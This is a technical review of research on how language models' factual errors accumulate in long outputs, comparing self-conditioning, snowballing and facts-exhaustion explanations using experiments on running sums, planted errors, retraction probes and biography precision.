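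Arora and colleagues tested which pattern real text follows by having GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, continue Wikipedia passages. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the prompt and continuation together were at most 512 tokens. They measured error as the gap between GPT-2's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia.

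They report that accumulated error grew almost quadratically, but the effect is much smaller than that suggests. When the model always picked the most likely token, total error was 61% above the lower bound. For a continuation of about 460 tokens, the upper bound is 460 times the lower one, so the measured total is far from the worst case. If that percentage grows steadily with length, as their chart indicates, going from 230 to 460 tokens multiplies total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for proportional growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

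These errors are also divergences from a reference model, not factual errors. GPT-2 often got stuck in loops, such as repeating that someone broke a blockade on 23 December, and a loop counts as an error whether or not the sentence is true. The reference model learned from human text too, so its probabilities may be a poor guide in strange contexts. Arora and colleagues acknowledge an opposing result from 2019 by He and colleagues, who found that language models can recover from unusual contexts by themselves.

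Exposure bias explains loops and incoherent text better than it explains snowballing. The claim that Varga studied in Vienna resembles thousands of true sentences about other people, so it doesn't give the model an unfamiliar context. Sampling results also support this distinction. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities cut GPT-2's excess error from 61% to 39%, but raising the temperature hardly changed how often GPT-4 defended its wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

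### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no stored knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and 57. A model that wrongly answers 90 in the first turn can still get the second turn right by answering 59, because turn accuracy measures only whether the latest addition was correct. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes.

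All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect in the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on.

The fall in accuracy could come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than in the first turn even when the history had no errors, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. They plot these accuracies but don't list exact values.

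Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of planted errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning had trained them to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. It could also be because the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they approached each turn fresh.

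Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers. The models may therefore have avoided building on their mistakes by ignoring earlier answers, without recognising the mistakes. Written reasoning alone didn't prevent self-conditioning in Gemma 3 models, which still self-conditioned with step-by-step reasoning in their history.

Asking models to check themselves gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total before each addition and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks used up its context window, and its accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and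 can lower accuracy.

Limiting Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it included, the longer the model stayed accurate. Trimming the context removes length as well as mistakes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of self-conditioning. Trimming also suits a running sum, where the latest total is the only earlier answer the model needs. A model writing a biography might repeat or contradict itself without its earlier text in context.

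Self-conditioning doesn't appear under all prompts. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller over 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or the real controller's in the context. With simple prompts, results were indistinguishable between the two histories. With an over-specified prompt, models that saw their own replies went wrong within ten turns and never recovered. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover, but handled it correctly when the real controller's replies replaced its own.

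A correct history also caused errors. The real controllers had mentioned wind and air pressure, so the models began to add such readings with made-up values.

### Carrying an old error or making a new one

A model can also stay wrong without making further mistakes. If it gets Varga's birth year wrong and later calculates her age from it, the age will be wrong even if the subtraction is right. A checker such as FActScore would count the wrong age as another unsupported claim, even though the model has not become less reliable.

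*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this carry-over in a bookkeeping task. Over 400 steps, Qwen3-8B received records that each contained a code and two numbers. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy the code, add the numbers, and report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in the context.

Around step 100, Serval set one of the model's counter values 10 above the true value. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so it made no mistakes as measured by turn accuracy. When Serval put the true count before each new record, all 20 runs returned to the correct value, typically within one step. It is unknown whether a single reminder would have been enough.

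*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar test by giving a fabricated fact to models that predict how a situation will develop. The fact kept influencing the predictions when each one became the input for the next. Its influence faded when the model reasoned through the intermediate steps without feeding its predictions back in.

By scoring each part of the task separately, Serval also found which abilities declined when no errors were planted. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but the chance per step of a first duplicate error rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model showed no clear decline in adding the numbers or copying the codes, though a moderate decline is possible.

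Much of the rise in duplicate errors came from later duplicates being harder to spot. After step 200, the model missed 28 of 160 codes repeated from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and repeats that far apart can only occur late. It got no worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, 39 times after step 200, up from once before. An average error rate can therefore rise late in a task partly because the late items are harder, which is the facts exhaustion hypothesis for biographies.

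Adding text to help the model could also cause errors. When Serval inserted a list of the codes already seen before each record, duplicate errors became rarer, but the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text had the same effect on the counter. These results come mainly from one small model with its reasoning switched off.

### Repeating an earlier wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing* (June 2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues tested what happens when a user repeats a question after the model has got it wrong. They planted one or more earlier turns in which the model gave a wrong answer and the user didn't object. In multiple-choice questions, they picked the wrong answer at random.

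The next table shows average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | No earlier mistakes | After one mistake | After five mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% |

One mistake cost the models between 10% and 41% of their original accuracy, and five cost them between 24% and 62%.

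Accuracy fell much more in some subjects than in others. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% after five mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that models are somewhat protected when they know the material well. Within a sample of GPQA questions, however, Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between how reliably a model first answered a question and how well it did after seeing a wrong answer.

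Accuracy can fall below chance because models copy the planted answer. Nam and colleagues looked at the wrong answers that seven small models gave on GPQA Diamond. After five planted mistakes, 65% to 94% of these wrong answers, depending on the model, matched the planted answer. A third would match by chance, since each question has three wrong options.

The models' answers also varied less, which Nam and colleagues describe as greater confidence. The researchers asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 bits to 0.20 after five planted mistakes and to 0 after ten. The models were converging on whatever was in the context, so entropy fell in a similar way when the planted answers were correct.

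Reasoning did not prevent the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had up to 2,048 tokens to think. Its accuracy on 43 geometry problems fell from 65% to 38% after two planted mistakes. GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 17%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about five points from 85%. Gemini's result seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. The results may differ because the planted answer here is to the same question, which makes it more relevant to the model's next answer than an old total in a running sum.

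Planted mistakes may also differ from a model's own. A random wrong answer can be planted on a question the model would otherwise get right, but a model's own mistake often means it can't solve the problem. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations with planted errors, which made the models much more accurate after such errors but didn't reliably help them improve on their own failed attempts.

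### When does a model take back a wrong answer?

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction using two sets of factual questions. One set asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asked for the celebrity child of a named parent. They kept only wrong answers that the same model contradicted in a separate session, for example by naming a different birthplace. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue.

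| Model | Wrong answers retracted, two-condition questions | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 2% |

The models could retract their answers but seldom did. When they did, the retracted answer was wrong between 77% and 99% of the time.

This could mean that a model's internal state marks the answer as false while it writes, but the model continues anyway. To test this, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate correct from incorrect answers on other question sets. They treated the probe's output as a measure of what the model "believes" at that moment.

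The probe was poor at identifying which of the models' own answers were wrong, but much better at predicting which ones they would retract. The models usually kept answers that their internal state marked as true, including false ones that they rejected in a separate session. Snowballing may therefore happen because a model doesn't use its knowledge while writing, even though it can when asked directly.

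Yang and Jia also found that this internal signal influences whether a model retracts. When they shifted the activations at the last token of the answer towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, whether or not they were correct. Shifting the activations towards "true" brought retractions close to zero.

It does this partly by affecting whether the model stops. Llama ended its response right after the answer in 74% of the two-condition cases, but almost never did so after the shift towards "false". Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced Llama to continue, raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57%, but made no difference on the celebrity questions.

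These findings complicate the idea that models fail to retract because training text rarely contains retractions. If that were the whole explanation, the internal signal should often mark an answer as false while the model continues anyway. After Yang and Jia trained Llama on examples that labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions and 90% of those to the celebrity questions. This result is harder to interpret because the training made retractions a normal way to continue but also brought the internal signal closer to the truth, which Yang and Jia consider the main reason for the improvement.

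The study left out reasoning models, which often stop to reconsider an answer. It also doesn't explain why a wrong answer looks true to the model. Perhaps the associations that produced the answer, such as those between a politician and New York, also make it seem correct.

### Do these results apply to factual prose?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks very different from writing a biography. Sinha et al. and Serval tested arithmetic and bookkeeping, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Nam et al. report accuracy losses on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Yang and Jia did test factual recall, but each answer was a single name.

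Self-conditioning could be weaker in prose than in a running sum. Every turn of a running sum has the same form, so a series of wrong answers is an easy pattern to continue, whereas a wrong birth date has little in common with a claim about a prize. Snowballing could be stronger in prose, because the claims in a biography depend on one another, unlike the numbers in a random list. For example, naming the wrong university can lead a model to name the wrong supervisor.

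The benefit of thinking may not extend to biographies either. In the running sum, each answer was a separate turn, and the software removed the reasoning between turns. A biography is usually a single response, so its early sentences are still in the context when the model writes the later ones. These experiments can't replace the direct test for error propagation in a biography.

### Errors across turns and between agents

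Errors can also spread from one response to the next. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,992 six-turn conversations about images, with a misleading premise in the third turn. Accuracy fell sharply in turns three to five but recovered significantly in the sixth, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again. When several AI agents pass work along, later agents may never see the original source. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, by which time a wrong figure could have become part of a calculation and then of a written conclusion. When the system checked the work at each handover, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end. Single agents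 can also get stuck on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues estimated from published records of failed agent tasks that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they judged this by hand from descriptions of what went wrong.

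## Is the decline caused by earlier errors or by running out of known facts?

Running out of well-known facts is the better-supported explanation for the slow loss of accuracy in long biographies. Earlier errors seem to make later ones more likely, but in factual prose the effect is mostly limited to the next claim.

The main evidence that running out of known facts causes the decline comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested why GPT-4o's precision falls as its biographies get longer. Chakrabarti argues instead that errors lead to more errors, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions.

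### How often does one false claim follow another?

If errors spread, false claims should bunch together. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography 0 if it was supported and 1 if it was not. They then calculated how strongly each mark correlates with the mark *k* claims later:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of claims, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the mark of claim *i* minus the biography's average mark. A result near 0 means knowing whether one claim is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. In the invented biography of Ilse Varga, where claims 5, 9 and 10 out of ten are wrong, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.15 because the last two errors are next to each other.

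The average correlation between adjacent claims (*r*<sub>1</sub>) was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. For claims two to eight places apart, the correlations were close to zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error propagation exists but is weak and short-lived.

Some of this correlation may come from counting one mistake more than once rather than from propagation. The sentence saying that Varga won the Linden Medal in 1964 contains two claims, that she won the medal and that she did so in 1964. If she never won it, both claims are wrong, and the checker records two errors in a row for a single mistake.

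The method is also bad at detecting gradual changes. An error rate that climbed steadily from 5% to 15% would produce a correlation of only about 0.01. And because the formula subtracts each biography's average, an early error that made the rest of the text less accurate would barely change the correlation. The near-zero values are therefore evidence against long runs of errors, but they can't rule out a slow build-up.

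Chakrabarti used Qwen3 models' answers to the LongFact++ prompts to compare how often a claim is wrong after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. The next table covers only mixed responses, which contain both kinds of claim. This excludes subjects that a model gets entirely right or entirely wrong. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
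|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

Over all responses, the ratio rises from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest, which Chakrabarti takes as a sign that errors compound more in larger models. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference in percentage points hardly changes. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which makes the denominator smaller.

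Randomness in picking tokens doesn't explain the effect. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio stayed above 1 at every model size even when the model always picked the most likely token. The ratio was 1.43 for the smallest model, 2.14 for Qwen3-4B and 1.79 for Qwen3-14B, so it didn't rise steadily with size.

A more serious problem is that mixed responses still differ in how hard their subjects are. Suppose half of the responses have an error rate of 15% and the other half 60%, and no error influences any other. A false claim is then more likely to come from the harder half, where the next claim is also more likely to be false. The pooled responses have an error rate of 29% after a supported claim and 51% after an unsupported one, which almost exactly matches the figures for Qwen3-8B.

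Keeping only mixed responses weakens this distortion but doesn't remove it. With eight claims per response, the same example gives 38% and 50%, a ratio of 1.3 even without any propagation. The correlations in Zhao and colleagues are less prone to this distortion because they compare each claim with the average of its own biography.

### A two-state model of neighbouring errors

A simple model makes the two sets of results comparable and shows what effects this kind of propagation can and can't have. It assumes that a claim's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the previous claim was wrong. The derivation was done for this report and comes from neither paper.

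Let *a* be the error rate after a supported claim and *b* the error rate after an unsupported one. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that claim *i* is wrong, then

$$e_{i+1} = a(1-e_i) + b\,e_i = a + (b-a)\,e_i$$

For Qwen3-8B in mixed responses, *a* is 0.29 and *b* is 0.50. The next table shows how the expected error rate changes over successive claims when the first claim is correct and when it is wrong.

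| First claim | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.0% | 35.1% | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Wrong | 50.0% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 36.8% |

Both rows approach the level at which *e* stops changing:

$$e^* = \frac{a}{1-(b-a)} = \frac{0.29}{0.79} \approx 0.37$$

Propagation of this kind raises the overall error rate from 29% to 37%, but it can't by itself make accuracy decline over hundreds of words. The gap between the error rate and 37% shrinks by 79% with each claim, so within about three claims, or about 13 words at the density of ChatGPT's biographies, it makes little difference whether the first claim was right.

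In this model, the correlation between claims *k* places apart is (*b* − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For Qwen3-8B, that is 0.21 for neighbouring claims, 0.04 for claims two places apart and 0.01 for claims three places apart. Zhao and colleagues also found a small correlation between neighbouring claims (0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 0.21 here) and almost none between claims further apart.

The model can also convert a correlation into a ratio of error rates. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's error rate after the opening sentence was 9.2%. With a correlation of 0.1, this implies an error rate of 8.3% after a supported claim and 18.3% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 2.2. So the effect that Zhao and colleagues call weak is larger, as a ratio, than the 1.71 that Chakrabarti presents as evidence of compounding. The ratio looks large because GPT-4o rarely makes an error after a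 supported claim.

If errors had no influence on the next claim, the share of all errors that would disappear is (*e*\* − *a*) / *e*\* = *b* − *a*. This is about 10% for GPT-4o and 21% for Qwen3-8B. Both figures assume that the whole correlation is causal, so they are probably too high for this type of propagation.

Earlier errors could still cause a slow decline if they propagated differently. Suppose that a claim's error rate is 5% plus half the share of all earlier claims that were wrong. If the first claim is correct, the error rate is 5% at the second claim, 8.8% after 100 words and 9.5% after 500. Every error has a lasting effect, so accuracy falls gradually even if all the facts are equally hard. Testing for this requires changing an early claim and checking whether the error rate in the rest of the text changes.

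### What happens after someone plants an error?

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, kept only the first sentence of each and asked a model to make that sentence false. In one example, the model changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from the original sentence and, separately, from the altered one.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
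|---|---|---|---|
| Precision with original opening | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Precision with altered opening | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The altered sentences had an error rate of 17.1%, against 2.9% for the originals, but the text after them was slightly more accurate than the text after the originals. If early errors caused the six-point drop in accuracy between the first sentence and the rest, the extra errors should have made the drop larger.

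The result also counts against the version in which errors have a lasting effect. If the first sentence contains five claims, that version predicts that the alterations would lower later precision by about three percentage points, but precision rose by 0.4 points. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, so the test can't exclude a small harmful effect.

The slight improvement probably doesn't mean that errors help. Continuations of the altered openings had an average of 58.6 claims, compared with 60.4 for the originals, and sometimes left out details that the model would have got wrong. For example, one original opening placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cleveland, and GPT-4o's continuation gave the wrong birth date for him. The altered opening placed him in Cincinnati, and the continuation didn't mention his birth date.

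GPT-4o neither corrected the false claim about Cincinnati nor built on it. It then placed Trivisonno's show on a Cleveland station and described him as one of Cleveland's best-known radio figures. The false city had little influence on a fact that the model seems to have learned well.

The planted errors were fairly mild. With five claims per sentence, a 14-point drop in precision is only about 0.7 extra false claims per biography, so some of the edits may have introduced no error the checker could detect. Many details in an opening sentence, such as an exact birth date, also have little effect on what follows. The model also received the sentence in a prompt, and it might treat a statement there differently from one it had just written.

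Amit and colleagues got a very different result with the DNA task, in which a model writes the complement of a long sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. They took a model's partial answer, replaced some correct letters with wrong ones or some wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They then compared that letter with the one the model had written at the same position after the unedited answer.

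Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and removing errors made it more likely to be right, but by less. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Zhao and colleagues did not find this kind of lasting effect in biographies.

The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, so an earlier error doesn't change which letters are correct later. Errors may still lead to more errors because the model continues the pattern of mistakes in its output, as in the running sums that Sinha and colleagues studied. The model might also use its recent output to keep its place in the sequence, but then errors in the last ten letters should matter most.

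The amount of error each study introduced could partly explain why their results disagree. Amit and colleagues could vary the share of a long answer they corrupted, while Zhao and colleagues changed one sentence. Nobody has reported a test that makes a fifth or a half of the earlier claims in a biography false and then lets the model continue.

### Is it the length of the text or the supply of facts?

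A longer response also gives the model more text to condition on, which could lower accuracy even if that text is all correct. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life, and its requested length varied from 100 to 500 words. The second was always about 200 words on the person's career, and they measured precision only in that section.

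The length of the first section made almost no difference to precision in the career section. Precision was 92.50% after the shortest early-life sections and 92.26% after the longest. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly with length, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

Zhao and colleagues designed this test to study length, but it also provides evidence about error propagation because a longer first section contains more errors. If about 15% of the claims are wrong, which is typical of the long single-topic sections in their next experiment, a 400-word first section has about 14 false claims and a 100-word one has three or four. The career section was just as accurate after the longer section as after the shorter one, so errors about one part of a person's life don't seem to make the account of another part less accurate.

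However, the shortest first section was 100 words, so the test would miss any effect of length that occurs entirely within the first 100 words. Amit and colleagues found a similar early effect in the DNA task. Accuracy fell as the answer grew even after they controlled for the share of earlier errors, but 95% of the fall had happened by about the 67th letter. Whether prose has a similar early drop is unknown. Measuring precision in a career section with nothing before it would help to find out.

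The test for facts exhaustion compared writing a lot about one topic with writing less about two. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate response, 400 words on their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two responses with about 200 words on each topic, and the second response reversed the order of the topics. Both conditions therefore had 800 words in total and 400 on each topic.

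| Topics | One topic per response | Two topics per response | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 2.25 |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 2.86 |

Splitting a response between two topics improved precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair of topics. The responses were the same length in both conditions, so total length can't explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model writing 400 words on one topic uses up its reliable facts and fills the remaining space with less certain ones.

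The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, because it halves the length of each continuous passage on a topic. A shorter passage makes the model less likely to run out of facts, but it also gives an error less room to affect later claims on the same topic. If the model gets the name of Varga's school wrong, it has more opportunities to add false details about the school in a 400-word account of her early life than in a 200-word one. The altered first sentences provide some evidence against the explanation based on earlier errors, but those edits seldom concerned something the model would go on to describe in detail.

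The gain is also modest. Asking for half as much about each topic lowered the error rate for early life and career from 14.0% to 11.7%, or by about a sixth, so most of the errors were already present at 200 words per topic. Part of the gain could come from the checker, BAFE, which can mistake obscure true claims for errors. A longer account of someone's childhood probably contains more of these claims.

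Running out of known facts may not be the whole explanation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* also found that accuracy fell by position when the prompt fixed the order of the questions, so the models could not choose to start with the facts they knew best.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred exhaustion from the model's output and couldn't observe it inside the model. Apart from the correlation analysis, they also tested only GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues' photograph experiments also support the exhaustion explanation, because telling a model about some of the objects in a picture made false objects appear earlier in its description.

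A more direct test would turn each claim in a biography into a separate question that doesn't give away the answer, and ask it several times in fresh sessions. If the model is running out of known facts, it should answer questions from later claims less reliably. If earlier errors are causing later ones, it should often correctly answer questions about late claims that it got wrong in the biography. Both explanations could be right for different claims, and this test would show how many errors fit each one.

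### Does help from a stronger model stop errors from spreading?

Chakrabarti's causal evidence comes from an experiment in which a larger model influences how a smaller one picks its tokens. The larger model, called an oracle in the paper, is also a language model that makes errors. It was Qwen3-32B in most of the Qwen3 tests.

For each token *x* that the smaller model might write next, the software measures how much the two models disagree:

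$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

*p<sub>M</sub>* is the smaller model's probability for the token and *p<sub>O</sub>* is the larger model's. A positive value means that the smaller model rates the token more highly. Averaging *δ* over the smaller model's probabilities gives the mean disagreement, *μ*, and the variance of *δ* around this mean is what Chakrabarti calls risk. The experiment reduces the variance while leaving the mean unchanged, by replacing the smaller model's probabilities with

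$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

The *λ* term lowers the probability of tokens on which the models disagree unusually strongly in either direction, and the *ν* term restores the original mean.

Suppose the smaller model has written "Varga studied in" and gives Vienna and Budapest 40% each and Szeged 20%. The larger model gives Vienna 20%, Budapest 60% and Szeged 20%. Halving the variance changes the smaller model's probabilities to about 24% for Vienna, 13% for Budapest and 64% for Szeged. Vienna and Budapest both lose probability because the smaller model disagrees with the larger one about them, overrating Vienna and underrating Budapest. The method therefore doesn't simply copy the larger model's preference, which here is Budapest, the right answer.

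The software makes this change only where the smaller model gives an unusually low probability to the token the larger model ranks highest. Each time, it adjusts two tokens and then lets the smaller model continue normally. In responses of about 256 tokens, this happened 16 to 48 times on average, depending on the model.

The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell in all six models that Chakrabarti tested. The smallest relative reduction was 35% (from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B), and the largest was 74% (from 45.7% to 11.9% in Llama-3.2-3B). Responses stayed about the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so shorter output doesn't explain the drop.

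These percentages are probably too optimistic. Chakrabarti varied how strongly and how soon the software intervened, then reported the setting that worked best for each model. The results for the Qwen3 and OLMo models also come from only about 20 responses each. Still, when the change began right at the trigger, every setting that reduced the variance also reduced errors in all six models, so choosing the best setting can't explain the whole effect.

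More importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate error propagation. A method that intervenes 16 or more times per response can prevent errors unrelated to any earlier mistake, so it would lower the error rate even if every claim were independent of the others. To test propagation, a researcher would have to correct one false claim and then let the model continue without further help.

The larger model's knowledge also affects both where the software steps in and which tokens lose probability. Holding the mean constant stops the method from steering towards the larger model's answers, but the method could still favour correct tokens. A token that only one of two models rates as likely is more likely to be a mistake, so filtering out strong disagreements could work as a general error check. A useful control would be to narrow the smaller model's probability distribution at the same points without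 using the larger model to choose which tokens lose probability. The smaller models were sampling at a temperature of 1.0, so narrowing the distribution might prevent some errors by itself.

Chakrabarti's second test comes closer to measuring error propagation. Chakrabarti took responses with two unsupported claims in a row, applied the method only between them, and checked what the model wrote in place of the second. The new claim was supported in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and setting.

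The comparison rate is zero because the test included only cases in which the second claim had originally been wrong. Some of these claims would have come out right if the model had tried again, and the figures for mixed responses give a rough idea of how many. After an unsupported claim, Qwen3-8B's next claim is correct about 50% of the time without the method, while the method produced a supported claim in 33% to 39% of cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures are 32% without the method and 21% to 28% with it. Only Qwen3-4B did better with the method, at 50% to 52% compared with 40%.

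The comparison is rough because the test used harder prompts, on which several models had made consecutive errors. The test also had no control group in which the model rewrote the second claim unaided, so it doesn't show that the method prevented anything.

No journal or conference is listed as having accepted the preprint, so its results are best treated as unreviewed and unreplicated. Its measurements of neighbouring claims are useful, and the reduction in errors could matter as a remedy, but neither shows that earlier errors cause most of the decline.

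### Why might a wrong verdict spread further than a wrong birth date?

Zhang and colleagues found that models regularly invent false support for a wrong answer, whereas GPT-4o's biographies were just as accurate after a false opening sentence. This may be because later claims depend on a wrong verdict but rarely on a wrong birth date. Any factors a model gives after saying that 9677 is not prime must be wrong, but it can still get all of Harrison Ford's films right after getting his birth date wrong by a year and a day. If this explanation is correct, an error should spread only to the claims that follow from it.

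The results also concern different distances between claims. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the false factors come immediately after the false verdict, so the error spreads from one claim to the next. The correlations in biographies are positive at this same distance. Snowballing can therefore be common in short explanations without causing a decline over several paragraphs.

Biographies also contain claims that depend on earlier ones. In the human-checked data from Min and colleagues, elaborations on earlier false claims made up almost a quarter of the claims counted against ChatGPT. This is close to the 21% from the two-state model for Qwen3-8B, though the two figures come from different language models and measure different things.

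The Trivisonno example suggests that the model's knowledge of the subject matters, as well as how much later claims depend on earlier ones. Many claims about a radio host's career could follow from the city where he worked, but GPT-4o still placed Trivisonno's show in Cleveland despite the false mention of Cincinnati. The model may have learned enough about him that the false city didn't affect this claim. With a more obscure person, it would have less information to draw on and might invent a career in Cincinnati.

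In the DNA results, earlier errors lowered accuracy even though each letter's correct answer doesn't depend on what came before it, so dependence can't be the only way errors spread. The hypothesis could still hold for prose if a model continues a pattern of errors mainly in repetitive tasks, where every item has the same form.

Testing the hypothesis would require planting different kinds of errors in the same biographies. One version of Varga's biography could give the wrong birth year, another could say she studied in Vienna, and a third could call her a composer instead of a botanist. Each would need a control version with a true statement of similar length in place of the error. Before seeing any results, researchers would list the kinds of later claims that depend on each error, such as the names of her teachers or the titles of her works. They would include both famous and obscure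 people.

If the hypothesis is right, the wrong profession should cause far more later errors than the wrong birth year, and those errors should be limited to claims that depend on the profession. Asking the model about those claims in a fresh session would then show which errors are snowballed. If unrelated claims also became less accurate, dependence would be the wrong explanation and self-conditioning a more likely one.

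## Why do single-answer tests miss these effects?

A short-answer test asks a model one factual question at a time, such as where Ilse Varga studied, and grades each answer separately. Each response ends after one claim, so the test can't show whether accuracy falls later in a text. It also can't show whether errors lead to more errors, because none of the model's own earlier claims are in the context. Min and colleagues warned in 2023 that short answers alone may not be enough to judge a model's factual precision, because they leave out errors that arise late in a text.

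Another difference is that the examiner chooses the facts in a short-answer test, while a model writing a biography selects what to mention and often how much to write. The model can leave out a fact it can't recall, but it can also keep writing after it has run out of facts it recalls reliably.

Short-answer results can be worse or better than long-form ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. In the biographies that Chakrabarti tested, an average of 76% of the claims made by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were supported. The smaller model is unlikely to be more accurate on the same questions, so SimpleQA's questions were probably harder than the facts a model includes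 in a biography.

Min and colleagues cite two studies in which search kept short-answer accuracy stable even for obscure subjects. But in their own test, PerplexityAI's precision fell by half in relative terms as the subjects of its biographies became more obscure. One good passage may be enough to answer a single question, but not to supply the dozens of facts a biography needs.

### The same questions, asked separately and together

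*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* compared short and long answers to the same questions. An OpenAI model wrote five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half rarely read. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question separately and all five in one response. In the combined response, later answers follow the model's own earlier ones, but the questions still determine which facts it covers.

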